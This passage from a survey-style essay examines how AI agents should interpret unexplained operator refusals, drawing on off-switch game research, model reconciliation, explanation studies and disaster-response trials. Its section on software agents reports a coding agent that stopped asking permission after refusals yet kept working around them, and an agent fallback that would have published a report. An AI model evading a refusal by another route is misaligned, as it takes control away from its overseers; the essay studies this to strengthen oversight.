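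When the human sometimes errs and the robot's model is correct, the best version of the second robot does better than the obedient one. It becomes less obedient as it learns, until it follows only correct orders. The best robot is completely obedient only if the human is perfectly rational.

The results change when the robot's model of the human's preferences is wrong. In the simulations, each decision involved ten possible actions, and the human's preferences depended on ten features of those actions. When the model left out some of these features, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than the obedient robot. When the model included extra, irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than the obedient robot.

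An order looks like a mistake to the robot if it makes sense only because of a feature missing from the robot's model. The drone agent could have a similar problem if its model didn't include other aircraft. It would have no good explanation for refusals caused by helicopters, and might gradually conclude that the operator was unreliable.

Milli and colleagues propose a test for this. The robot obeys its first ten orders. For each order separately, it finds the preferences that would make that order most likely and checks whether it would have chosen the same action given those preferences. A robot with a suitable model should nearly always agree, because it can usually find some preferences that make a single order sensible. If it often disagrees, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. In simulation, this robot did better than the one without the test when its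 model was missing features, and just as well when it wasn't.

The paper recommends aiming for robots that can eventually judge which orders to follow, but erring on the side of obedience in the meantime. That seems right for refusals too, although a refusal gives the agent less to learn from than an order does, because it rules out one action without identifying the one the human wants.

### When both sides have private information

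The Off-Switch Game also assumes that the human knows everything the agent knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped this assumption and found that an agent can have good reason not to ask even a perfectly rational human for approval.

In their main example, a user wants an agent to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, but the agent doesn't. The agent knows whether the deletion code is of the legacy or the modern type, but the user doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

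| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, a user with version 1.0 should refuse, because the code's payoff is equally likely to be −5 or 3. A user with version 2.0 should approve. The average payoff is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

They can do better if the agent runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The user answers as before, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. The gain comes from the user with version 1.0, who would have refused legacy code that was good for their computer. Refusing would have been rational given what they knew, but still a mistake.

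Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything relevant that the other knows, it can decide alone without any loss. When neither side does, extra information can have unexpected effects. In a variant with three operating system versions, telling the user the full version number instead of just its first digit raised the best average payoff from 1 to 4/3, but the agent asked less often.

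This is a reason for the agent to share what it knows before it takes the decision away from the operator. If the agent could tell the user which type of code it had, the user would approve only the two good combinations. The average would be (3 + 5) / 4 = 2, better than 1.75, and the agent could ask every time. The paper proves more generally that an agent that can communicate everything it has observed can always defer without loss. A partial report doesn't guarantee this, and in some of the paper's examples, letting the agent send more messages makes it defer less.

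The proofs assume that asking carries no penalty. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, adds a penalty for asking and examines how the operator interprets the question. A warehouse robot is about to make a fast grasp from a high shelf, and its sensors show a partly collapsed bracket that the operator can't see. For the operator, the grasp is worth +430 if the rack is sound and −840 if it isn't, and they put the chance of a fault at 0.3. That gives an expected value of +49, so they would let the robot continue even if it asked. Asking would incur a penalty of 100 and change nothing, so the robot makes the dangerous grasp without asking.

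The outcome is different if both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. The question then tells the operator that something is wrong, and they stop the grasp. (The robot in the model can only continue or ask. A real one should also be able to cancel the grasp itself.)

This signal disappears under strict management by consent. The agent asks about every action, so asking alone does not warn the operator, and the agent has to state any hazard in the proposal. Tong's model also suggests that an agent that asks too rarely learns less about what the operator values, because its main evidence is the operator's overrides, which it receives only after asking.

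### Reading a refusal as a deliberate signal

In the flood search, where the prior probability of danger was 0.03, a refusal could never raise it above 0.12. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) reports a similar ceiling in robots that infer people's goals from their actions.

In one example, a human and a robot take turns building one of two shapes from blocks, and each has one block left to place. The human wants both blocks at the side, but the robot thinks the human probably wants one at the side and one on top. The robot interprets the human's move as if the human were working alone and not considering how the robot would respond.

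A block at the side is the only good move for the shape the human wants, but it is one of two equally good moves for the other shape. Seeing the human place a block there therefore only doubles the robot's odds on the right shape. If the robot starts with more than two thirds of its belief on the wrong shape, it still favors that shape and puts its own block on top. If the human puts their block on top instead, the robot puts its block at the side, and they build the wrong shape in both cases.

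The ceiling disappears if the robot assumes the human chose the move partly to influence it. A human who wants the mixed shape can then signal this by placing a block on top, so a block at the side must mean they want the other shape. If the human is perfectly rational, one move makes the robot certain.

In the flood search, this would give more weight to a refusal from an operator who knows how confident the agent is. It would misread an operator who was clearing their screen in a hurry. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that such a robot responds more readily to people even when its model of them is inaccurate, which is useful when the main worry is an overconfident agent. They demonstrated this with simulated blocks, not with human operators.

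### How language models react

Language models can be trained to ask at the right times, at least in artificial settings. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) extended the Off-Switch Game to tasks with several steps and trained two copies of a language model, one as the agent and one in place of its human supervisor. On average, the agent asked at 99.4% of the risky steps and 3.9% of the safe ones. But no human supervised the agent, and they designed the tasks so that asking and receiving oversight always avoided the harm at a risky step. The experiment therefore didn't test how an agent should treat a mistaken refusal.

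Language models may change their minds too much when someone disagrees with them. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) compared a model's changes in confidence with those of an ideal Bayesian. The model's confidence moved 2.58 times as far as it should have after advice that contradicted its answer, but only about 1.1 times as far after advice that supported it. An agent with this tendency might give up on Sector B for the rest of the day after one doubtful refusal. Most of the off-switch papers address the opposite problem, stubbornness.

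Training a model to stand its ground against unexplained disagreement could lead it to discount an operator who has evidence but hasn't stated it. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) separates messages that merely express disagreement, such as "are you sure?", from messages that supply new evidence, and argues that training against the first should preserve a model's ability to respond to the second. A bare refusal is hard to classify because it states no evidence, but the operator may have just heard from a helicopter pilot on the radio.

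## Finding where the two assessments differ

When the operator refuses without explanation, the agent in the flood search has reason to doubt its plan but doesn't know which part is wrong. It can ask the operator, or compare its own model of the situation with what it thinks the operator believes.

### Asking for a reason

| What the operator gives | What the agent learns | Demand on the operator |
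| --- | --- | --- |
| A bare "no" | Drone 2 may not go | One click |
| A choice from a short list | "Other aircraft", if the list includes it | Reading the list, then one click |
| Free text or speech | "Helicopter entering from the south, clear in ten minutes" | Composing a sentence |
| An answer to a targeted question | Whether another drone could go to Sector B | Reading the question, then one click |

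A list is quick to use and easy for software to interpret, but it covers only the reasons its designers thought of. If it has no entry for other aircraft, a busy operator may pick the closest entry, and the agent will record a false reason. Free text lets the operator add details such as when the sector will be clear, which would establish the scope of the refusal. It also takes the most effort from an operator who may be on the radio at the time. Nobody seems to have compared all four formats with working operators, so it's hard to say how long each one takes.

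A targeted question is useful if the answer could change what the agent does next. Suppose the agent has standing permission to use Drone 4. It estimates a 40% chance that the operator refused because of danger in Sector B, 30% that the reason was Drone 2's battery, 20% that something elsewhere was more urgent, and 10% that the operator clicked the wrong button. With the earlier payoffs of 10 and −20, sending Drone 4 to Sector B immediately has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so the agent should hold it back.

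If the agent first asks "Could another drone go to Sector B?", it can send Drone 4 after a yes and hold it after a no, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The answer settles the agent's next step without revealing the operator's full reason for refusing. "Is Drone 2's battery too low?" takes no longer to answer but is worth only 3, because after a no the chance of danger would be 57%, and the agent would have to hold Drone 4 back even though the sector might be safe.

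These figures are based on a correct answer and exclude the operator's time. The agent should not interrupt the operator if the burden of doing so is more than 6 on the same scale.

### Model reconciliation

The agent may be able to narrow down the disagreement before it asks anything. Model reconciliation, a method from automated planning research, starts from the idea that a good plan can look wrong to someone with a different model of the problem. A model here covers the starting state, the goal, and each action's requirements, effects and cost.

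In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) give a robot its own model, M_R, and an estimate of the person's model, M_H. The robot's plan π is optimal in M_R, but in M_H either a better plan exists or π doesn't work.

The robot explains its plan by giving the person facts that bring M_H closer to M_R. An explanation is complete if π has the lowest possible cost in the updated model, M̂:

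C(π, M̂) = C*(M̂)

Here C(π, M̂) is the cost of the plan in the updated model, and C*(M̂) is the cost of the best plan in that model. A minimally complete explanation is a complete explanation with the fewest changes.

Their example is Fetch, a robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Someone who doesn't know this expects it to pick up a block, drive across the room and put the block down, so tucking the arm looks like a wasted step. The minimally complete explanation is the single fact that moving requires a tucked arm.

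The robot doesn't have to mention its torso, but the plan will look wrong again if the person later learns that moving requires a lowered torso and doesn't know that tucking the arm lowers it. A slightly longer explanation that includes both facts would prevent this.

For the flood search, suppose the agent's model and its estimate of the operator's differ in three ways:

| Fact | Agent's model | Agent's estimate of the operator's model |
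| --- | --- | --- |
| Drone 2's battery | Fresh | Nearly empty |
| Drone 1's position | At base | Still in Sector A |
| Drone 3's camera | Working | Broken |

With a nearly empty battery, Drone 2 couldn't reach Sector B and return, so the operator would want to leave it where it is. Correcting the other two facts wouldn't change that, but correcting the battery reading would make the flight worth 10, compared with 0 for staying put. The minimally complete explanation is therefore "Drone 2 has a fresh battery".

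In some of Chakraborti and colleagues' test problems, minimal explanations were only about a fifth as long as the full list of differences. But on one problem with toy blocks, the search for a minimal explanation took 18 seconds when the models had three differences and nearly two hours when they had ten. The method also assumes that the robot knows the person's model and that the person can plan as well as the computer.

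People seem to explain plans in a similar way when they have to be brief. In a follow-up study, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) asked participants to explain a robot's route to a teammate with an outdated map. Most listed every difference between the maps, but when asked to give as little information as possible, most gave minimally complete explanations.

### When the agent is missing something

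The battery explanation doesn't help if the operator already knows about the battery and refused because of the helicopter. The agent can't learn about the helicopter by comparing its two models because neither includes it. A minimal explanation also leaves out everything the agent thinks the operator already believes, including "the air in Sector B is clear", the one statement the operator could have corrected.

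*Progressive Explanation Generation for Human-robot Teaming* (2019) notes that in this kind of model reconciliation, the robot assumes its own model is right, but an explanation can lead to an error report if that model is wrong. This is a good reason for the agent to state the assumptions its plan depends on most, even when it thinks the operator shares them.

The agent could also search in the other direction, for the smallest change to its own model that would make the refusal correct. But in the flood search, any of three changes would be enough: danger in Sector B, a faulty battery reading, or a more urgent job for Drone 2. The agent still has to ask the operator which one is right. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) describes a similar problem with ordinary model reconciliation, where there may be several minimal explanations and users don't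 value them equally.

*On Model Reconciliation* (Ho and Tran, 2022) presents a dialogue for a robot that doesn't know the human's model at all. The robot sends its plan, along with any facts it thinks the human needs. The human can accept the plan, point out that some of the facts are redundant, explain why an action wouldn't work, or offer a better plan. An explanation of why an action wouldn't work would help the drone agent most. For example, a reply that Drone 2 cannot enter Sector B because the air is not clear would identify both the action and the missing condition.

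In Ho and Tran's example, block A is on block B, and the goal is to put B on A. The human thinks this takes one step. The robot explains that it must first be holding B, and then that it can't pick B up while something is on top of it. The human accepts the robot's four-step plan but still has a mistaken belief about how to take one block off another. Agreement on a plan therefore doesn't show that the human's and robot's models match. Ho and Tran also assume perfect communication and honest replies, and their system uses a program in place of the human.

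An operator can also question a plan by adding a constraint to the problem. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), a person's question about an alternative becomes an extra constraint on the planner. If the flood operator asked "Why not use Drone 4?", the agent would make a plan that used Drone 4 and compare it with the original. This helps if the choice of drone is the problem, but it won't reveal the helicopter.

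Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, let a user correct the robot directly. The robot is an arm on a wheelchair for people with severe motor impairments. When a user asks why it can't do something, a language model checks whether the robot recognises that kind of object, whether the action is available, whether the robot has located the object, and which condition for the action is unmet. The robot might explain that the microwave is closed. If the user replies that it is open, the software changes that entry in the robot's model.

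In tests on 40 recorded or constructed episodes, each run three times, the system correctly explained every failure to locate an object. It was right about missing conditions 79% of the time, or 92% after the researchers added a dictionary of unusual names. For example, the robot's database listed a kitchen cabinet under its IKEA product name, and the language model sometimes misidentified it as an IKEA bag. No users have tested whether the system helps them. It can correct only facts about the current scene, and teaching it a new skill takes an expert.

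If the agent in the flood search simply overwrote its model, changing Sector B from "clear" to "unsafe", it might keep drones away all day. It should instead record that the operator reported a helicopter at a particular time, and that report should expire or prompt the agent to ask about it later.

### Deciding whether to contest a belief

Sometimes the agent has good evidence that the operator is mistaken. *Response Generation in Collaborative Negotiation*, by Chu-Carroll and Carberry, describes a dialogue system that decides when to raise such a disagreement and what to say about it. The system uses a propose-evaluate-modify cycle, in which one party proposes actions and beliefs and the other evaluates them. If the second party doesn't accept them, it proposes changes, which the first party evaluates in the same way.

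In their example, the system tells a user it thinks Dr. Smith is teaching AI next semester. The user disagrees because Smith is going on sabbatical next year.

The system starts with the user's supporting reason, the sabbatical, and weighs the evidence for and against it. Each piece of evidence is only as strong as the fact itself or the fact's link to the conclusion, whichever is weaker. The system is very confident that Smith postponed the sabbatical until 1997. It is fairly confident that Smith won't be visiting IBM next year, which also counts against a sabbatical because Smith apparently wants to spend it there. It therefore rejects the claim about the sabbatical, and with it the user's conclusion about the course.

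If the evidence on each side had been similarly strong, the system would have shared information with the user before deciding. It also ignores disagreements that don't matter to the plan. If it had accepted that Smith wasn't teaching AI, it would have had no reason to argue about the sabbatical.

Next, the system looks for the belief whose correction is most likely to settle the dispute. If correcting the user's supporting reason would be enough, it chooses that, so here it addresses the claim that Smith is going on sabbatical next year. It predicts that a flat denial won't convince the user and looks for evidence to add. When several pieces of evidence would work, it chooses the one it is most confident about, then evidence that is new to the user, then the shortest argument. It replies that Smith has postponed the sabbatical until 1997 and so isn't going next year.

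Suppose the flood operator refuses the flight because "Drone 3 has already searched Sector B". If the agent's log shows that Drone 3 turned back halfway, the agent should tell the operator, because this addresses the operator's reason. But if the operator refuses because of a helicopter, the agent's only contrary evidence may be a map that doesn't show every aircraft, and in that case the agent should accept the operator's report.

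Chu-Carroll and Carberry worked through examples and didn't test the system on people. They also assume that both parties are honest and will change their minds if the evidence is good enough. Under management by consent, the refusal stands during any discussion, and further discussion takes more of the operator's attention.

### Conflicts the operator hasn't noticed

None of these methods will work if the operator doesn't notice the agent's message. *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems* (Tessier and Dehais, 2012) studies this problem as part of a wider analysis of conflicts between people and automation. It defines two agents, human or artificial, as being in conflict when a goal of one prevents the other from achieving one of its own. The refused flight is a conflict in this sense because the operator's goal of keeping the air clear prevents the agent from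 searching the sector.

They pay particular attention to control over shared resources, such as a robot's steering. If the human and the machine can each take control back from the other, they may compete for it indefinitely. Software detects conflicts by comparing models of expected and unwanted behaviour with readings from the machine, the operator's actions, and measurements such as gaze and heart rate. An earlier paper, *Adaptive Autonomy for a Human-Robot Architecture* (Mercier, Tessier and Dehais, 2008), defines a conflict as a mismatch between a plan and its execution, and classifies conflicts by who or what disrupted whose plan. The refused flight would count as an operator's order that overrides the agent's plan, even though the underlying cause is a helicopter in the outside world.

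In *What the heck is it doing?*, Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais separate conflicts over goals and resources from knowledge conflicts, in which the two sides have compatible goals but different information. For example, during a test in July 2011, an unmanned helicopter was flying to its first waypoint when it began to rain, and a safety pilot took manual control. While landing, the pilot accidentally flew over the waypoint. The software moved on to the next phase of the mission, but the operators' procedure did not. When the rain stopped and the automatic flight resumed, the helicopter headed for the second waypoint. The operators, who expected it to go to the first, began to panic.

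Pizziol and colleagues represented this case as a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between states when events occur. The software's token had moved to the second phase, but the human's token was stuck in the first because the event that should have moved it had already passed. Designers can search for such deadlocks before anyone uses the system. They can then require both sides to make the change together, or have the software notify the operator, who may still miss or misread the message.

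Tessier and Dehais report an experiment in which many operators did miss such messages. Thirteen people supervised a ground robot searching for targets. Once it found one, they took manual control to identify the target from a video display. The researchers then triggered a battery failure, and the robot started back to base on its own. The battery icon turned orange, the control mode blinked and changed, and the words "Back to base" appeared on the screen.

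Nine of the thirteen didn't understand what was happening. Eye tracking showed that they hadn't looked at the relevant parts of the screen. They kept trying to identify the target while the robot kept trying to go home. Tessier and Dehais attribute this to attentional tunnelling, in which someone concentrates so hard on one task or display that they miss important information elsewhere.

In a second experiment with 11 people, the researchers replaced the video for four seconds with a message about the battery failure. Nine immediately let the robot return. The other two said they had understood the problem but thought there was enough time to continue. The message had given them the information they lacked, so the remaining disagreement was about how long the battery would last. The groups were small and the two experiments were separate, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

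For the drone agent, this suggests putting an urgent question where the operator is already looking. But a question that covers the display could hide the helicopter just as the operator is trying to track it.

### Explanations that persuade people wrongly

In another part of their 2018 study, Chakraborti and colleagues had 27 people act as commander of a simulated rescue robot and judge whether its plans were the best available. Most judged correctly after an explanation. But every plan in the study was workable, so the results don't show whether the explanations would have persuaded people to accept an unworkable one.

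More recent experiments suggest this is a real danger. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. With explanations, people followed correct advice 74.6% of the time, compared with 69.9% without. But they didn't get better at catching mistakes. They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their accuracy improved because they followed a fairly reliable system more often.

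The researchers also showed some participants separate assessments based on a car's photographs and its specifications. When the two agreed, people caught only 25.0% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 37.5% when they saw just the combined advice. Agreement did not indicate accuracy in this experiment, and both assessments came from the same model. Similarly, the drone agent might show that two of its databases list Sector B as clear, even though neither would include the helicopter.

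Overall, the participants refused about 39% of wrong advice and 28% of correct advice. That gives a refusal a likelihood ratio of 1.4, far below the 4.5 assumed for the flood operator. The participants probably had little private information, whereas the flood operator can get some by radio.

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) analysed the choices of 283 people who predicted whether university students would drop out, saw an AI suggestion, and then made a final choice. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched 48% of the time if its suggestion was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong.

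Written explanations were the most persuasive, and people given them spent about four times as long on their second decision as they did with no explanation. Among people with no experience of AI, 76.7% switched after a written explanation when the AI was right, and 73.3% switched when it was wrong. People with experience were more discriminating, with 51.1% switching when the AI was right and 36.9% when it was wrong. This analysis was exploratory, and the researchers didn't test the subgroup differences statistically.

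People may not read explanations closely either. Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in one explanation, and 87% of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check missed it. The AI had agreed with their first choice in that case, so they had little reason to read on. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also found that explanations made no detectable difference to how often people relied on wrong advice, although people rated them as more helpful than no explanation.

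Mishra and colleagues suggest that their explanations failed to expose errors because the explanations described how the AI reached its advice without adding evidence about the car. The drone agent could avoid this by giving the operator something to check. "Sector B has the highest search priority" is a reason to approve the flight, whereas "My map shows no aircraft, but it only includes those that broadcast their position" would remind the operator to mention the helicopter.

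The agent's explanations must also be true. In their 2017 method, Chakraborti and colleagues allow only changes that match the planner's own model. They point out that without this rule, a planner could generate explanations it knows to be false.

### When the stated reason is wrong

Operators can also give the wrong reason. They may not want to admit that they distrust the agent, may choose the first plausible entry on a list, or may be mistaken about why they refused. None of these studies compared stated reasons with real ones, so it's unclear how often this happens.

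The agent can treat a stated reason as evidence without taking it as certain. Suppose the operator chooses "low battery" from a list of reasons. If operators choose it 90% of the time when it is the real reason and 10% of the time when it isn't, the chance that the battery was the reason rises from 30% to 79%. The chance that the operator refused because of danger in Sector B falls from 40% to 12%, which is still too high for the agent to mark the sector as safe.

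The operator's later answers can help test the reason for a refusal. An operator who was worried only about Drone 2's battery should not object to a fully charged drone making the same flight. If they refuse that too, the battery probably wasn't the whole reason.

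## Suggesting an alternative

An alternative is useful only if the operator's objection to the first proposal doesn't also apply to it. The agent therefore needs some idea of what the operator is ruling out, which may be one action, a method, an effect or the whole goal.

| What the operator rules out | In the flood search | An alternative that respects it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The exact action | Drone 2 may not fly to Sector B, because its battery is low | Drone 4 flies to Sector B |
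| The method | No drone may take the planned route, because it crosses a hospital's landing pad | Drone 2 flies to Sector B by another route |
| The effect | No aircraft may be in Sector B, because a helicopter is coming | A boat crew searches Sector B |
| The goal | Nobody needs to search Sector B, because everyone there is safe | None, so the drone needs other work |

If the agent reads the refusal too broadly, it gives up on a sector that another drone could have searched. If it reads the refusal too narrowly, it proposes sending Drone 4 towards the helicopter. Under management by consent, the operator then has to refuse again. But if the agent has standing permission to use Drone 4, it can send the drone before the operator has a chance to refuse. So when an alternative resembles something the operator has just refused, the agent should ask first, even if it could normally act without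 asking.

### Software agents that find another route

Coding agents run into this problem often, because there is usually more than one way to do a job on a computer. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use such agents and surveyed 115. One interviewee was debugging with an agent in a mode that should have made it ask for permission. After the interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee felt it had worked around the refusals and couldn't tell whether its new approach complied with them.

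Continuing with a task after a refusal isn't necessarily a breach. Salerno and colleagues point out that agents are designed to look for alternatives, and that users often want them to, for instance when the agent can finish the task without seeing sensitive data. Problems arise when the user objects to the purpose of an action but the agent treats the refusal as covering only that step. A user who refuses access to a file of passwords may mean only that the agent shouldn't open that file, or that it shouldn't attempt anything that requires the password. The paper recommends that tools let users say which they mean.

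The survey suggests that many objections are broader than a single command. Of the 107 people who answered the questions about permissions, 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 67.3% were less likely to approve a request that didn't fit the task. Both objections would apply to any command with the same result. On the other hand, 31.8% said they check which file a request names, and 25.2% focus on the command or title. A refusal's scope may therefore depend on which part of the request the operator read. (These are people's own accounts of their habits, and the story of the agent that stopped asking comes from one person.)

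The scope of a refusal is clearer if the operator can refuse an approach before the agent starts on individual steps, because someone who rejects a plan has plainly rejected more than one command. Anthropic's announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the coding agent's plans but only 3% of its permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for routine commands, and many users seem to approve them by reflex, so the gap doesn't measure how often people dislike an approach.

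### When an alternative defeats the refusal

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of ways to keep agents within their permissions, stresses that permission for one route to a goal need not cover another. In its example, an assistant preparing a report could process approved records locally, or retrieve a larger set and send it to an outside analysis service. Both routes produce the report, but the second discloses much more.

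They turn this into a condition on plans. If G is the set of permissions the agent currently has and A(π) is the set that plan π needs, the agent should look for a plan that does the job well enough and satisfies:

A(π) ⊆ G

An alternative plan needs nothing beyond what the agent already has. If no such plan exists, the agent can request a specific extra permission, negotiate a more modest result, or ask for clarification.

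After a refusal, this condition isn't enough, because the operator may have ruled out something that the agent's permissions still technically allow. Suppose R is the set of effects the operator has ruled out and E(π) is the set of effects the plan would have. The agent then needs a second condition:

E(π) ∩ R = ∅

The plan must have none of the refused effects, R. If the agent has standing permission to use Drone 4, sending it to Sector B meets the first condition but fails the second if R includes "an aircraft in Sector B". R is hard to determine when the operator refuses an action without explanation, because the agent must then infer which effect the operator is refusing.

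An alternative respects a refusal if it avoids what the operator objected to, or if the operator approves it knowing that its effect is similar, for example after changing their mind about the risk. It defeats the refusal if it brings about the refused effect by other means without new approval. This is true even if the agent didn't mean to evade the refusal, because the operator still ends up with the result they refused.

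One objection is that an agent following this rule would ask about too many harmless alternatives. This matters because a third of the people surveyed by Salerno and colleagues said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and more requests would probably make this worse. As a reasonable compromise, the agent can go ahead without asking if the alternative is already within its permissions and clearly does less than the refused action, such as reading one approved record instead of a whole database. If the alternative does something different, or the agent can't tell, it should submit a new proposal and mention the refusal that led to it.

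Agents can change an action's effect while simply trying to finish a job. In one incident Anthropic describes, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, and its fallback would have made the report public. An automated check blocked the fallback and prompted the user for instructions. The obstacle was a technical failure, but an agent could respond to a refusal in the same way.

The wording of the refusal that reaches the agent also matters. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to the software that runs a language model as an agent, warns that a bare "denied" invites retries and workarounds. It recommends that the message say who or what refused and that the action did not take place. For firm rules, the message should also forbid workarounds. Such wording can discourage a model from trying the action again in another form but can't prevent it, and the guide lists how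 often models make such attempts as an open question.

A refusal message can also list what the agent may still do. In *APPA* (2026), a system that controls how information moves through an agent's work, a refusal comes with a list of every route the current policy still permits. The agent, or a person with the right authority, can choose one or none. This works when somebody has written the relevant policy in a form software can check. It wouldn't help with the helicopter, since no policy covers it.

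It is safer for an agent to read an operator's approvals narrowly and refusals more broadly, at least until the operator explains the refusal. In *APPA*, a ruling applies only to one specific call. This works well for approvals, but an agent that treated refusals the same way would have to disregard the operator's objection as soon as it changed a detail of its request.

### Refused assignments in AtomicOrchid

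Disaster-response trials show what can happen when an agent records the wrong scope. In *Human-Agent Collaboration for Disaster Response*, Ramchurn, Wu and colleagues tested a planning agent in AtomicOrchid, a game that people play outdoors with smartphones. In the story, a satellite carrying radioactive fuel has crashed, and players must carry victims, animals, fuel and other targets to safety before a radioactive cloud covers the area. Each target needs two players with particular roles, such as a medic and a firefighter for a victim.

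The agent decided who should work together and sent each player a target, a partner and a rough direction. The players were the operators here because they received the instructions, and they could accept or reject each assignment with a tap. The agent was tested in two half-hour sessions, each with eight players, and most of the players were students.

If a medic refused a target, the agent removed every team that would put that medic on that target and then planned again. It could still send the other medic to that target.

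Players refused 11 assignments, all of which would have split an existing team or paired people who were far apart. The proposed partners were 86 metres apart on average in refused assignments and 12 metres apart in accepted ones. In nine cases, the next plan gave the player an assignment that fitted their current team. In the other two, the player had to refuse again first. Ramchurn and colleagues believe that without the option to refuse, the players would have ignored the plan.

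In *Social Implications of Agent-based Planning Support for Human Teams*, Jiang, Fischer and colleagues studied video from the same sessions and found that 10 of the 11 refused assignments had interrupted a task already under way. After a refusal, the agent kept the player away from the refused target for one minute, but some players expected to get their previous task back, and others expected a new partner for the same target.

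This rule could work against the person who refused. In one case, two players were walking to target 44 when the agent told them to split up. One was to go to target 44 with somebody else, and the other was to go to target 31. Both refused and kept walking. Under the agent's rule, the first player's refusal barred them from target 44, which was where they were trying to go. Fifteen seconds after the order to split up, the agent sent that player to target 46 with a new partner, and six seconds later it sent them to target 37 with yet another. The player gave up and went to find the latest partner. (At about the same time, headquarters told the original pair that they wouldn't reach target 44 anyway.)

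Both new assignments satisfied the constraint the agent had recorded, but they broke up the team, which the players had already refused. The agent had recorded "not this player on this target for a minute", while the players seem to have meant "not while we're in the middle of something". A constraint that kept the pair together until they finished would have been closer to what they meant. Jiang and colleagues recommend avoiding interruptions, and reassigning both partners at the same time if a team has to split.

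How often players followed an instruction depended heavily on what it disrupted:

| Situation | Instructions | Followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existing team gets a new task | 23 | 21 (91%) |
| Team must split after finishing a task | 10 | 5 (50%) |
| Instruction interrupts a task | 18 | 4 (22%) |

Counting only refusals also understates how often players disagreed with the agent. The agent told players 17 times to join a distant partner, and they did so only once. They refused 11 of these instructions and simply didn't follow the other five, so an agent that learns only from the reject button would have learned nothing from those five.

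A refusal could affect people who had nothing to do with it, because replanning reassigned tasks across the whole group. Jiang and colleagues found that players didn't seem aware of this. Constraints from refusals can also accumulate until no plan satisfies them. Each session had only two medics, so if both refused the same victim, no team could rescue that victim until one of the bans ended. Ramchurn and colleagues suggest that a person could step in and encourage players to justify their refusals or to refuse less often. *In-the-loop or on-the-loop?* (Fischer, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2017) describes a later trial in which people at headquarters inspected and corrected the agent's plans.

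The players rescued 12 and 11 targets in the two sessions with the agent and 8 in the one session without it. Three sessions are too few to establish that the agent caused the difference, and they can't isolate the effect of letting people refuse.

### Planning for refusals in advance

Wu and colleagues, several of whom also worked on AtomicOrchid, prepare for refusals by giving their planner a rejection model, Δ_N(s, a), which is the probability that, in situation s, exactly the responders in group N refuse the joint plan a and everyone else accepts. With three responders there are eight possible groups, including the empty one, and their probabilities add up to 1. The probability that everyone accepts is Δ_∅(s, a). The model covers groups because tasks need several people, so one refusal can spoil the plan for the others.

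Each responder can refuse up to k plans in one decision step. The planner therefore tracks the situation and each responder's refusal count, j = (j₁, …, jₙ). After it proposes a plan, there are three possibilities.

1. Everyone accepts. They carry out the plan, the situation changes, and the counts return to zero.
2. Some responders refuse. The situation stays the same, their counts go up by one, and the planner proposes whatever its policy holds for the new counts.
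3. Everyone has already refused k times. Nobody can refuse again, so the plan goes ahead.

Every refusal also has a cost, C, which makes the planner favour plans that people are likely to accept. For example, suppose one plan is worth 10 but has a 60% chance of refusal, and another is worth 8 with a 10% chance. The planner can propose each of them once, and gets nothing if the team refuses both. The expected value of each order is:

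- Better plan first: 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−C + 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × C) = 8.32 − 0.66C
- More acceptable plan first: 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−C + 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × C) = 7.6 − 0.16C

If C is 1, the planner should start with the better plan, which gives 7.66 instead of 7.44. If C is 2, it should start with the more acceptable plan, which gives 7.28 instead of 7.00. If C is set too high, the planner may therefore hold back a good plan that the team would have accepted two times in five.

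The paper's reward formula doesn't quite match this. It depends on how many refusals came before the current proposal, so taken literally, it rewards the first plan even if the team refuses it and applies the penalty C to the second even if they accept. According to the paper's explanation, the team earns the normal reward only when everyone accepts, as in the example above, so the formula is probably a mistake.

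Keeping a count for each responder makes the planning problem much larger. Each count can take k + 1 values, from 0 to k, so n responders have (k + 1)ⁿ possible combinations in every situation. With eight responders and a limit of three refusals, that is 4⁸, or 65,536. Wu and colleagues give the number as kⁿ, or 6,561, which leaves out one of the values each count can take. The correct figure is about ten times as large, which strengthens their case for a faster search method.

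### The two-pass search

The planner can't examine every situation, because the test problem has more than 2 × 10⁴⁰⁰ of them even without refusals. The planner instead uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures and builds a tree of the choices that led to them. The search spends more effort on choices that have done well or that it has rarely tried.

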